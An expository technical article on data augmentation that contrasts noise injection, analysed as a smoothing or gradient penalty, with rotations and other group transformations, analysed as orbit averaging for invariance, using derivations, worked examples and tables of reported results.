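# Noise augmentation and symmetry augmentation: smoothing a learned function versus making it invariant

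## Training on altered copies of the data

Data augmentation is the practice of training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples, usually without changing the labels. A programmer with ten thousand labelled photographs can flip, rotate, blur or crop each one to get many more training pictures with little effort. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace the idea at least to Baird, who in 1992 built a program that deliberately produced degraded images. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, point out that some recent models of protein folding and of the shapes of molecules rely on augmentation where earlier designers would have built the symmetry into the network. Adding random speckle to a picture alters it very differently from turning it on its side, and researchers disagree about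 whether the two improve a model in the same way.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x, such as an image, with a label y, such as "shoe". The model is a function f containing numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to bring the predictions f(x) close to the labels. A loss function measures how far off a prediction is. The squared loss, (f(x) − y)², is the easiest to analyse, and *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that classifiers trained with it do about as well as those trained with the more usual cross-entropy loss.

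The aim of training is a low loss on new inputs, which is called generalisation. Nobody has access to all possible inputs, so training minimises the average loss over the available examples, and a model with enough parameters can do that by memorising them. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing a fifth of the labels with random ones. The network's final error was 0.28% on the randomly labelled images, which is possible only by memorising them, and 16.6% on the test images. The same kind of network had a test error of 5.6% after training on clean labels.

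Statisticians divide the error on new inputs into parts, two of which are bias and variance. If many training sets were drawn from the same source and a fresh model trained on each, bias would be the gap between the truth and the models' average prediction, and variance would be the scatter of their predictions around that average. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, links high bias to a model too inflexible to capture the structure in the data, and high variance to a model so flexible that it also fits the accidents of its particular sample (over-fitting). The two standard remedies for over-fitting are to reduce the number of parameters or to add a penalty to the loss that disfavours some functions (regularisation). A third is to add random noise to the inputs. Bishop's informal reason is that the noise will "smear out" each data point, making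 it hard to fit the network precisely to any single one.

Augmentation helps in practice, and it helps most when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without random flips and crops, using first the full training set and then half of it, and repeated each run 15 times. Augmentation raised test accuracy in both cases, and by more with half the data.

### Four alterations of one image

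One picture in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of clothing, shows a shoe. A computer stores the picture as a list of 784 brightness values.

*Additive noise* changes each of the image's 784 pixels by adding an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Each copy shows the same shoe with speckle. The copies lie roughly 28σ from the original, since 28 is the square root of 784.

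*Erasing.* *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that leaves an image unchanged half the time. The other half, it overwrites a random rectangle covering 2% to 40% of the image with random values. On the shoe, that is about 16 to 314 pixels. This cut one network's error on Fashion-MNIST from 4.01% to 3.65%. Two related methods are cutout, which blanks one block, and masking, which blanks scattered pixels.

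*Mixup* averages the shoe, pixel by pixel, with another training image, such as a T-shirt, giving the shoe a weight of λ and the T-shirt a weight of 1 − λ. It averages the labels with the same weights. At λ = 0.7, the picture is a shoe with a faint T-shirt laid over it, and its label is 0.7 shoe and 0.3 T-shirt. Zhang and colleagues draw a new λ at random for each training step. Mixup is the only one of these four alterations that changes the label.

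Rotating an image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves its pixels without changing their brightness values. Measured pixel by pixel, an upside-down shoe can be as far from the upright one as some other garment is, but its label is still correct. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) remark in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that no rotation of a shoe will make anyone mistake it for a T-shirt.

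### Groups, orbits and invariance

Anyone can undo a rotation. Mathematicians have a name for a set of transformations with that property, provided that chaining two of them together never leads outside the set: a group. The formal definition, as Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, give it, is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to three conditions:

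- The combination is associative: (gh)k = g(hk).
- The set has an identity, a member that changes nothing.
- Every member g has an inverse in the set, a member that undoes it.

The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees meet all of these conditions. Doing one rotation after another adds the angles and drops any full turn, so 180 followed by 270 gives 450, which is the same as 90. Adding angles is associative. The rotation by 0 is the identity, 90 and 270 undo each other, and 180 undoes itself.

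Erasing part of an image has no inverse. If two pictures differ only inside one rectangle, such as a shoe with a logo and the same shoe without it, blanking that rectangle in both makes them identical, and no transformation can send one blanked picture back to two different originals. Zhong and colleagues contrast erasing with flipping, which they note loses no information, and they describe their own method as adding "block noise".

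Some sets of rotations are not groups either. Rotations of up to 15 degrees either way all have inverses, but two turns of 10 degrees make 20, which is outside the set. Practitioners often use such limited ranges, and Lyle and colleagues allow for this, since augmentation can be carried out whether or not the transformations form a group. Noise is an odd case because each noisy copy is made by a translation, and the set of all translations is a group. The translation adds one fixed list of 784 numbers to the image, and subtracting the list undoes it.

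The orbit of an input is the set of all the versions of it that a group's transformations produce. The shoe's orbit under the four rotations is four pictures, and because every rotation has an inverse, each of the four has that same orbit. Three properties of a function f need keeping apart:

- Invariance: the output is exactly the same at every point of an orbit. In symbols, f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group.
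- Equivariance: the output transforms in a way that matches the input. If f draws the outline of the shoe, then rotating the picture rotates the outline. Invariance is the case where the matching change is no change at all.
- Insensitivity: the output changes little under small alterations. A classifier that gives the clean shoe a score of 0.93 and a faintly speckled one 0.92 is insensitive to that speckle, and it is not invariant.

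Lyle and colleagues warn that the literature often uses "invariant" for the last of these, and cite work where it means only "not changing very much". Much of the confusion about noise and symmetry comes from this loose usage.

### How the augmented loss splits

The augmented loss of an example is its loss averaged over all the random alterations of it. For the shoe and its four rotations, this is a mean of four numbers, and for additive noise it is a mean over infinitely many speckled pictures. Instead of computing the full mean, each training step uses one freshly altered copy. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to gradient descent on the augmented loss, with steps that are noisy but correct on average.

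Some groups are also too large for full augmentation, which uses every transformation, so partial augmentation uses a sample. Full augmentation is easy with four rotations but impractical for a task where the order of 20 points does not matter, since 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) proved in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* that, for suitably regular losses, one fixed random sample can replace the whole group, with no need to draw a new sample each time. A sample on the order of log|G|/ε² transformations, where |G| is the size of the group, is enough to bring the gradient of the fully augmented loss below ε. The standard guarantee for fresh sampling needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ draws.

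With the squared loss, the augmented loss of one example separates into two parts. Write x′ for a random copy of x, y for the label (the same for every copy), and m for the average of f(x′) over the copies. The error on one copy is

f(x′) − y = (f(x′) − m) + (m − y),

and squaring it gives

(f(x′) − y)² = (f(x′) − m)² + 2(m − y)(f(x′) − m) + (m − y)².

Now average over the copies. The last term is the same for every copy, so it stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because f(x′) − m averages to zero by the definition of m. The average of the first term is the variance of the prediction. So

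augmented loss = (m − y)² + variance of f(x′) across the copies.

Suppose the label is 1 and the model's scores for the four rotations of the shoe are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.11. This equals the squared error of the average score, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, plus the variance of the scores, 0.02.

The derivation needs only the squared loss and a label that is the same for every copy, so it covers noise, erasing and rotation, but not mixup, which changes the label. It holds for any f and any way of making the copies, however far they lie from the original. The algebra is the same as in the bias-variance decomposition, but the randomness has a different source. The augmented loss contains the variance of one model's predictions over copies of one example, whereas the bias-variance decomposition contains the variance of predictions across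 models trained on different data. Augmentation penalises the first variance directly, which is meant to lower the second.

For other losses the split is approximate. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that are linear in some fixed set of features of the input. It finds that the augmented loss is roughly the loss at the average of the copies' features, plus half the variance of the output across copies times the curvature of the loss. The squared loss has a constant curvature of 2, so the approximation is exact in that case. Leen's earlier paper, *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, measures each copy's prediction against the prediction on the unaltered input. This gives the original loss, plus the average squared change in the output, plus a third term for the correlation between that change and the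 model's error. The third term disappears only under special conditions, for example when the model already fits the data as well as possible. Measuring from the average prediction over the copies removes it.

Every augmentation that keeps the label therefore penalises the variance of the prediction across copies. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) likewise explains that averaging the losses over several copies of an input encourages similar predictions for all of them. Which functions this penalty favours depends on where the copies lie. Speckled copies lie close to the original, so a function that is nearly flat around it gives them all similar predictions. The four rotated shoes are far apart. A function can rise and fall steeply between them and still return the same value at all four, while a function that is flat around the upright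 shoe may give the upside-down one a quite different value.

### Three accounts and five questions

In the smoothing account, Bishop treats small amounts of noise on the inputs as a gradient penalty, an extra loss term proportional to the squared slope of f. In the symmetry account, Chen and colleagues treat augmentation with a group as averaging over orbits, which lowers the variance of what a learner estimates from its data. In the third account, Lin and colleagues put noise, erasing and group transformations into a single framework for linear models, where the effect of an alteration depends only on the average and covariance of the copies it produces.

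Bouyahia and colleagues find the same division between regularisation and group averaging across the theoretical literature. Chen and colleagues insist on it. They call the addition of noise "fundamentally different" from what they study, because noise cannot produce exact invariance. Leen had already put the two together, with added noise as the special case in which the transformations are random translations. Five questions help to decide between them:

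1. Can additive noise count as an invariance, with translations as the group?
2. Does training on transformed copies ever give exact invariance, or only insensitivity?
3. How many extra training examples is each kind of augmentation worth?
4. Which common corruptions, meaning naturally occurring damage such as sensor noise, blur, fog or compression, does each kind protect against?
5. When does each kind do harm, for instance by lowering clean accuracy, the accuracy on undamaged test data?

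## Noise as smoothing

Bishop derived his gradient penalty assuming that the noise is small. A separate, older result gives the best possible function for noise of any size.

### Bishop's derivation

Take one training example with label y and add noise ε to its input x. The components of ε are independent, each with mean zero and variance σ². If f is smooth and the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the output on the noisy copy in terms of the slopes and curvatures of f at x:

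f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂ᵢf + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf

Here ∂ᵢf is the slope of f with respect to input i (one pixel, for an image), and ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf is a second derivative, the rate at which that slope changes as input j changes. Call the linear sum A, call the quadratic sum with its ½ B, and write r = f(x) − y for the error on the clean input. The squared error on the copy is

(r + A + B)² = r² + 2rA + 2rB + A² + terms with three or more factors of ε.

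Now average over the noise:

- 2rA averages to zero, because every εᵢ does.
- 2rB averages to σ² r Δf, where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives ∂ᵢ∂ᵢf. This is because εᵢεⱼ averages to σ² when i and j are the same and to zero otherwise.
- A² averages to σ²|∇f|², where |∇f|² is the sum of the squared slopes, for the same reason.

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves

augmented loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² [ |∇f|² + (f(x) − y) Δf ].

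The last term of Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½. This error doesn't affect his final result, because the term drops out.

The augmented loss splits exactly into the loss of the average prediction plus the variance across noisy copies. To order σ², the variance is the gradient term. The curvature term comes from the average prediction, which noise moves from f(x) to about f(x) + ½σ²Δf(x).

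The function f(x) = x² gives a simple check of the formula. At x = 1, its slope and second derivative are both 2. If the label there is 1, the error is zero and the formula gives an augmented loss of 4σ². The exact loss is 4σ² + 3σ⁴, so at σ = 0.1 the approximate loss is 0.0400 and the exact loss is 0.0403. For a linear model, the second derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact and the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, as in ridge regression.

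### When the curvature term drops out

The gradient term is never negative, but the curvature term can be. For the same f(x) = x² at x = 0, where the function is flat, a label of 2 gives an error of −2. The second derivative is 2, so the bracket equals −4, and noise of σ = 0.1 lowers the loss from 4 to about 3.96. A sharper parabola would lower it more, so a network trained directly on the approximate formula could reduce the loss without limit by curving upward more and more sharply wherever its predictions were too low. Bishop therefore calls the full formula unsuitable as a training objective.

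His main result is that the curvature term disappears at the minimum. Over a large data set, the function with the lowest squared error returns the average label at each x. Small noise shifts that function by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, then, the average of f(x) − y over the labels at x is itself of order σ², and the curvature term, which carries another σ² in front, is of order σ⁴. The derivation has already discarded terms of that size. What remains is

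(f(x) − y)² + σ²|∇f|²,

which is an ordinary gradient penalty. Single errors need not be small. If half the examples at some x have label 0 and half have label 1, the best output is 0.5, every example has an error of 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the errors still cancel. The full formula and the simplified one are different functions of the network's weights, but they share a minimum.

The argument assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the average label, and it applies only to the end of training. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) note in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that if a network's predictions are too high or too low on average, the curvature term may encourage very high curvature and lead training to a poor solution. Driving the errors close to zero is feasible when the label has a few components, but often impossible when the network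 has to reproduce its whole input.

Two recent papers give similar conditions. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), on decoding speech from recordings made outside the skull, derives the same kind of penalty. It states that the second-derivative term vanishes if the network is locally linear in the directions of the noise, or if the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is close to zero. This gradient gets closer to zero as training converges. *Noise & pattern* (2025), on spotting defects in images, adds the same noise to the input and the target image. The penalty then pulls the network's derivative towards the identity, so that a small change in the input tends to reappear unchanged in the output. Here too, the second-derivative term shrinks with the training error.

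For a yes-or-no classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, whose output f is a probability, Bishop finds that noise adds a penalty proportional to |∇f|²/(f(1 − f)). The weight on |∇f|² is 4 at an undecided output of 0.5 and about 101 at a confident 0.99. But a network normally computes a score first and squashes it into a probability, which flattens f near 0 and 1. The weight on the squared slope of the score is therefore f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so noise smooths the score most where the classifier is undecided.

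If training with noise and minimising the penalised loss lead to the same minimum, the noise is optional. Bishop suggests minimising the penalised loss directly, or even training without noise or the penalty and then correcting the weights in one step. His companion report on four ways of controlling a network's complexity, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), recommends explicit regularisation over training with noise for most practical purposes.

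### Where the expansion breaks down

A Taylor expansion uses only the derivatives at x, and large noise moves the copies to places those derivatives do not describe. For the parabola at x = 1, the formula gives 4 at σ = 1, but the true augmented loss is 7. At x = 0 with the label 2, the formula gives 0 at σ = 1, but the true loss is 3. For any larger σ it gives a negative loss, which is impossible for an average of squares. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, describe the exact effect. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise changes it the way conduction changes the temperature along a metal bar. Peaks sink and troughs fill in, and more noise corresponds to more time. They also show that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally.

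The formula can also fail for piecewise-linear networks, including the many that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, x). These networks are made of flat facets joined at creases, so their second derivatives are zero inside each facet and undefined at the creases. Take a single unit at x = −0.1 with a label of 0. Its output, slope and second derivative are all zero, so the formula predicts no penalty for any σ. With σ = 0.5, though, 42% of the noisy copies land beyond the crease, and the true augmented loss is about 0.09. *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues, 2019) replaces the second derivative with a finite difference. This is the change in slope between x and a nearby point, divided by the distance between them, and it measures how sharply the facets meet.

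Averaging a function over noise smooths it. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) proves that, for Gaussian noise at any σ, the averaged function's gradient is no larger than the original's by any of the usual measures of overall size.

### The best function without an expansion

Suppose the network can represent any function at all and trains on endless noisy copies of n examples. With the squared loss, the best output at a point u is the average label of the copies that land there. Copies of an example xᵢ land at u with a frequency proportional to exp(−|u − xᵢ|²/2σ²), so the best function is

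f(u) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−|u − xᵢ|²/2σ²).

Statisticians already knew this Gaussian-weighted average of the training labels as kernel regression. In the early 1990s, Koistinen and Holmstrom identified it as the function that noise training approximates, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*. The argument does not require σ to be small or f to be differentiable.

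To illustrate the formula, suppose there are two training points, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, and σ = 0.5. The point x = 0.25 is 0.5σ from the first and 1.5σ from the second, so the weights are e^(−0.125) = 0.88 and e^(−1.125) = 0.32, and the prediction is 0.32/(0.88 + 0.32) = 0.27. At x = 0 the weights are 1 and e^(−2) = 0.135, and the prediction is 0.135/1.135 = 0.12. The network outputs 0.12 there, even though the training label is 0, because about one in eight of the noisy copies that land there came from x = 1. By symmetry it outputs 0.88 at x = 1. Fitting both labels exactly would give a higher average loss over the noisy copies.

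Other noise levels give other curves through the same two points:

| σ | Prediction at x = 0 | Prediction at x = 0.25 | Slope at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

A straight line through the two points has a slope of 1. With σ = 0.1, the best function is nearly a step. It is flat around each training point, and halfway between them it is 25 times as steep as the line. The small-noise formula allows this because its penalty applies only at the training points. Noise therefore makes the function smoother close to the data, but an unrestricted function can still be very steep between examples that are many σ apart.

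When the data are dense and evenly spread, the weighted average becomes the true function blurred by a Gaussian of width σ. The blur preserves the shape of a wave sin(ωx) but multiplies its height by exp(−ω²σ²/2). At σ = 0.1, a wave with ω = 5 keeps 88% of its height and one with ω = 25 keeps 4%. Losing the fast wave is an improvement if it was an accident of the sample, but introduces bias if it was real. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports that, in a small test problem, training networks for 25,000 steps with input noise of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 made the gradient of the learned function more stable but added a bias that grew with the noise level.

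Images are usually far apart compared with the noise. If the nearest T-shirt in the training set is a distance of 10 from the shoe, measured over all pixels, and σ is 0.5, the T-shirt's weight at the shoe is e^(−200). The best function then copies the label of the nearest training image, and the noise barely changes it. Much larger noise would begin to blend the classes. Nearest-image matching is a weak way to classify pictures, so the rest of a network's success must come from limits on which functions it can represent and which ones its training tends to find.

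Koistinen and Holmstrom compared real networks with kernel regression, which applies the ideal weighted average directly. They drew 40 noisy samples of a sine curve and fitted them with a network of 40 weights, repeating the experiment 100 times. The network's mean squared distance from the true curve was 0.0218 without noise added in training and 0.0104 with it. Kernel regression reached 0.0045 or 0.0037, depending on how they chose σ. On a classification problem with two overlapping classes and 44 training points, noise cut the network's error from 28.1% to 18.9%, slightly below kernel regression's 20.1%. The best possible error was 11.6%. They add that their noise level and sample size happened to be favourable, and that the noise level can't be chosen blindly.

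The effect of noise can also be calculated exactly for some restricted models, such as kernel methods, which build their predictions from a fixed similarity function between inputs. *Random Smoothing Regularization in Kernel Gradient Descent Learning* (2023) shows that averaging the estimator's values over noisy copies of the input replaces this function, in expectation, with a blurred version of itself.

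*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second is trained. The noise can be as large as the natural spread of the inputs. As the number of noisy copies per example goes to infinity, training on them becomes equivalent to training on clean data with a different activation function and a weighted ridge penalty. The proof relies on a conjecture about when certain random quantities behave like Gaussians. Simulations closely match the result, and 180 copies per example nearly reach the limit.

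Their analysis also shows how a finite number of noisy copies affects memorisation. Without noise, this model begins to fit its training set perfectly when it has as many adjustable weights as examples, and its test error peaks there. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, the peak moves to ℓ times as many weights. Bishop's informal picture of noise "smearing out" each data point is quite accurate here, since the network has to match ℓ scattered points instead of one.

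### Experiments with networks, 2011 to 2020

The network experiments in this part are old and used models that are small by present standards, but they are still the most direct tests of whether noise and a gradient penalty have the same effect.

Rifai and colleagues kept the ordinary loss on clean inputs and added a gradient penalty evaluated at a noisy copy of each input. Expanding the penalty as Bishop expanded the loss gives the usual squared slope plus a term proportional to σ² times the squared second derivatives, which also discourages curvature. Noise on the inputs alone produces such a term only at order σ⁴, which is a hundred times smaller at σ = 0.1. They wanted this term because a gradient penalty at the training points guarantees flatness only for an infinitesimal step away from them. Their example is a function that is flat at the tip of a spike and nearly vertical on either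 side. Their expansion also contains a product of first and third derivatives that can be negative, so the problem they criticise in Bishop's formula recurs one order higher.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with networks of one or two hidden layers. MNIST has 10,000 test images and USPS has about 2,000. The test errors were:

| Training method | MNIST | MNIST, black and white | USPS |
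|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| L2 penalty | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.60% |
| Noise on the inputs | 1.33% | 1.70% | 4.85% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.60% |

Noise and the gradient penalty perform almost equally well on all three data sets, as Bishop's result predicts. Combining them gives a consistent but small extra gain, 14 more correct images on MNIST and about five on USPS, and the table has no error bars. The networks in the table used smooth activation functions, but networks of rectified linear units gained less from noise than from the gradient penalty alone. That would make sense if the extra curvature term produced the additional gain, because these networks have no curvature inside a facet.

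Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, added noise to the hidden layers too. Noise at layer k passes through the rest of the network, so its effect on the output depends on the slope of the output with respect to that layer. For the squared loss, the main penalty is half the noise variance times the square of this slope, summed over layers. The remainder contains the higher derivatives, including Bishop's curvature term. On networks 256 units wide, the penalty exceeded the remainder for every batch they tried at the start of training, at variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger through the first 100 steps. In later tests, networks trained with the penalty and networks trained with noise had similar test losses throughout. Their argument applies mostly to the beginning of training, so it complements Bishop's, which applies at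 the end.

Camuto and colleagues then analyse the penalty in terms of frequency. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and a wave sin(ωx) has a slope of ω cos(ωx). The squared slope grows with ω², so a wave with ten times the frequency and the same height is penalised a hundred times as much. Training with noise therefore favours functions built from low frequencies. The effect is strongest near the output, because the penalty includes the slope of layer k with respect to the previous layer once for every noisy layer below layer k. To test this, they trained six-layer networks to fit a sum of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, with and without noise of variance 0.1 in each layer except the last. The networks trained with noise learned lower-frequency functions, and only their weights showed the predicted ordering from layer to layer. Camuto and colleagues consider this a protection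 against over-fitting. They also find that classifiers trained with noise have wider margins between classes and confidence levels closer to their true accuracy.

The results of LeJeune and colleagues fit the smoothing account less well. They trained image classifiers with small shifts and horizontal flips, and measured the slopes and the sharpness of the creases. On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised a residual network's test accuracy from 84.9% to 91.0% and cut its roughness on test images from 0.50 to 0.12, but the average slope did not fall (105.4 before, 107.8 after). A plain convolutional network gained about four points of accuracy with no drop in roughness. When they left out augmentation and penalised roughness directly, roughness fell but test accuracy did not improve, and a heavier penalty reduced it. Smoothness alone therefore did not produce the benefit of shifts and flips, though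 noise might behave differently.

### Noise shaped to the data

Ordinary Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, but real data vary more in some directions than in others. The manifold hypothesis is the common assumption that real inputs lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If pictures of clothing could vary in only 20 independent ways, Gaussian noise added to their 784 pixels would have, on average, less than 3% of its squared length along the surface. The rest would push the picture off the surface, towards images that never occur.

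Bishop's derivation extends to noise with covariance Σ, which describes how strongly the noise varies in each direction. The penalty becomes ∇fᵀΣ∇f. If f has slopes of 3 and 4 along two axes, noise of σ = 0.1 in both directions gives a penalty of 0.25. The same noise along only the first axis gives 0.09, because the slope of 4 is not penalized.

Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, compared ordinary noise with three kinds adapted to a surface. Tangent noise is a Gaussian sample with the part that points off the surface removed. Geodesic noise starts in the same direction as tangent noise and covers the same distance, but follows the shortest path along the surface, so the noisy copy ends up on the surface. Brownian noise takes many small random steps along the surface. They show that the penalty from tangent noise depends only on the slope of f along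 the surface, so it doesn't limit how steep f can be in the direction pointing off it.

Their tests used surfaces in three dimensions with known formulas: three spheres (one squeezed, one irregularly deformed), two rings, and a Swiss roll, which is a sheet rolled into a spiral. On each they drew 200 training points (40 on the deformed sphere) and trained a three-layer network to learn a function defined on the surface. They reported each method at its best noise level, averaged over five runs. The test errors, relative to training without noise, were:

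| Surface | No noise | Ordinary | Tangent | Geodesic | Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0.98 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.16 |
| Squeezed sphere | 1.00 ± 0.15 | 1.01 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.17 | 1.01 ± 0.16 | 0.96 ± 0.18 |
| Deformed sphere | 1.00 ± 0.26 | 1.08 ± 0.26 | 1.10 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.92 ± 0.23 |
| Fat ring | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.09 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.09 |
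| Thin ring | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 1.24 ± 0.24 | 1.13 ± 0.24 | 1.10 ± 0.21 | 1.13 ± 0.18 |
| Swiss roll | 1.00 ± 0.18 | 1.00 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |

Geodesic and Brownian noise clearly help only on the Swiss roll, where they halve the error and ordinary noise does nothing. Every other difference is within the error bars, including the advantage that Jacobsen and colleagues see on the deformed sphere. The weighted average may explain the result on the roll. Neighbouring turns of the spiral are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, so ordinary noise mixes labels from unrelated turns. On the two surfaces where Jacobsen and colleagues plotted error against noise level, the results with geodesic and Brownian noise were also less sensitive to the choice of σ, which is useful because σ is hard to set. They expect larger gains in higher dimensions, where more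 of the ordinary noise points off the surface, but they did not test that.

Noise can also be shaped to match known disturbances. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* adds noise with the covariance of real recording artefacts, so the penalty applies mainly to directions in which the artefacts vary. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injects structured noise inside image networks and reports that, for most natural changes to the images, noise with a mismatched covariance gave little or no benefit over no noise.

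For most real data, the formula for the surface is unknown, so *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) estimates the surface from the examples. The method combines each input and its numerical label into one point, finds that point's neighbours, fits a curved patch through them and samples new points from the patch. Each new input has its own new label, so training on these points encourages f to follow the trend of the neighbouring data rather than stay flat around each example.

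## Transformations as symmetry

A rotated shoe is still a shoe, however far its image is from the upright one in input space, so the symmetry account does not use distance. It assumes that the transformations form a group and, in its simplest version, that all points in an orbit are equally likely to appear in the data.

### Averaging over an orbit

The account starts from a uniform distribution on the group. For a finite group, this gives every transformation the same probability, so each of the four rotations of the shoe gets a quarter. For all rotations of the plane, the angle is uniform between 0 and 360 degrees. The distribution is defined by the property that combining a random transformation with a fixed one changes no probabilities. For example, a uniformly random angle plus 90 degrees is still uniformly random. Mathematicians call this distribution the Haar measure, and every compact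 group has one, including all finite groups and the rotations in any number of dimensions.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, treat orbit averaging as an operator O, a rule that turns one function into another:

(Of)(x) = the average of f(gx) over a uniformly random g.

Averaging f(gx) over a uniformly random element g of a symmetry group always gives an invariant function. Replacing x with hx, for any h in the group, gives the average of f(ghx), which is the same because gh is also uniformly random.

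An eigenvalue of O is a number λ for which some non-zero function satisfies Of = λf, so that averaging only rescales it. Since Of is already constant on every orbit, averaging it again changes nothing. That forces λ² = λ, and the only possible eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The functions with eigenvalue 1 are exactly the invariant ones. Those with eigenvalue 0 average to zero over every orbit. Every function is the sum of one of each kind:

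f = Of + (f − Of).

Orbit averaging keeps a function's invariant part, Of, and removes the rest. For the shoe's four scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7, the invariant part is 0.7 at all four, and the removed part is 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0.

If the data distribution is also invariant, the two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over the data. On each orbit one part is constant and the other averages to zero. Elesedy and Zaidi deduce that Of is the closest invariant function to f in mean square. It also follows that when the true function t is invariant,

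mean of (f − t)² = mean of (Of − t)² + mean of (f − Of)².

On a single orbit, the augmented loss splits in the same way. Averaging never increases the squared error here, and it strictly reduces the error of any function that varies along orbits. Elesedy and Zaidi use this to derive an exact formula for the gain in linear regression.

Their example of the split uses points in the plane, drawn from a Gaussian centred on the origin, with all rotations as the group. Each point has a radius r and an angle θ. Rotation changes θ but not r, so an invariant function can depend only on r. The function r³cos θ averages to zero around every circle, so averaging removes it. A function such as r·cos(r − 2θ)·cos(r + 2θ) contains both parts. By a standard identity it equals ½r·cos 2r + ½r·cos 4θ, and averaging leaves only the first term.

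Gaussian noise blurs a function, shrinking each wave in it by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency and the noise level. Orbit averaging has no adjustable strength, and what it keeps does not depend on smoothness. It deletes r·cos θ completely, although that function is only a gentle slope across the plane, and it leaves sin(100r) unchanged, although that function oscillates rapidly as r grows.

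To make f equivariant, one also undoes the transformation on each output before averaging. If f draws the outline of the shoe, then for each of the four rotations one rotates the picture, applies f and turns the outline back, and then averages the four results. The same split holds for this averaging operator.

### Why averaging reduces variance

Chen and colleagues apply the same operation to the data. Let X be a random example, and suppose that gX has the same distribution as X for every g in the group, which they call exact invariance. For pictures of clothing, this would mean that upside-down shoes are as common as upright ones. Their invariance lemma then has four parts, for any function f with finite variance:

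- Of(x) is the mean of f(X) given that X lies somewhere on the orbit of x.
- Of(X) and f(X) therefore have the same overall mean.
- The variance of f(X) equals the variance of Of(X) plus the average variance of f within an orbit.
- For any convex function φ, the mean of φ(Of(X)) is no larger than the mean of φ(f(X)).

We can illustrate the lemma by adding a T-shirt whose four rotations score 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with all eight pictures equally likely. The overall mean is 0.45 and the variance is 0.0775. The variance within orbits is 0.02 for the shoe and 0.01 for the T-shirt, an average of 0.015. After orbit averaging, every shoe picture scores 0.7 and every T-shirt picture scores 0.2. The mean is still 0.45, and the variance has fallen by 0.015 to 0.0625.

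The lemma is useful because it applies to almost any function f. If f is the loss at fixed model parameters, the augmented loss estimates the same expected loss as the ordinary one, but with less variance. The same holds for the gradients used in training. If f is an estimator, a rule that turns a whole data set into an estimate, then averaging its estimates over transformed copies of the data set leaves the bias unchanged and lowers the variance.

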